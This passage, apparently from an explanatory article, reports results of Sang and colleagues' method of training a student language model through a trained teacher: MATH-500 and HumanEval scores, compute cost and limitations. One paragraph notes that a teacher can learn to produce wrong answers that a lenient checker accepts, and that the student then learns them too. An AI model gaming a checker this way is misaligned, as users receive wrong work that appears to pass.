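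The ordering was the same with other models. A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 59.8% on MATH-500 after direct training, 55.4% after following an untrained teacher with 70 billion parameters, and 62.1% after following the trained teacher. On the HumanEval programming test, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 87.9% after direct training, 87.5% after following an untrained teacher, and 91.2% after following a trained one.

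The sparse reward became more useful to the student after the student had learned from the teacher. When Sang and colleagues used half of the problems for the first three stages, the 1.7-billion-parameter student reached 75.4% on MATH-500. Direct training on the other half then raised this to 78.5%, while the same amount of extra training on the problems already used raised it only to 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher gave a similar result, 79.3%.

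Training through the 8-billion-parameter teacher took about four times as much computation as training the student directly. Training the student directly for longer, with a similar amount of computation, raised its MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 76.1%, so computation alone doesn't explain the gain from using the teacher. A developer with plenty of training problems and little computing power would have less reason to use the method.

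The student can learn the teacher's faults. If the checker accepts some wrong answers and the teacher learns to produce them, the dense reward encourages the student to produce them too. HERO offers little protection against such answers either.

Sang and colleagues didn't test tasks that need an expert's judgement. For short stories, the first stage would be the obstacle, because training the teacher directly on expert scores would require far too many of them. The teacher would probably need its own learned grader, with an expert checking the teacher's stories for signs of decline.
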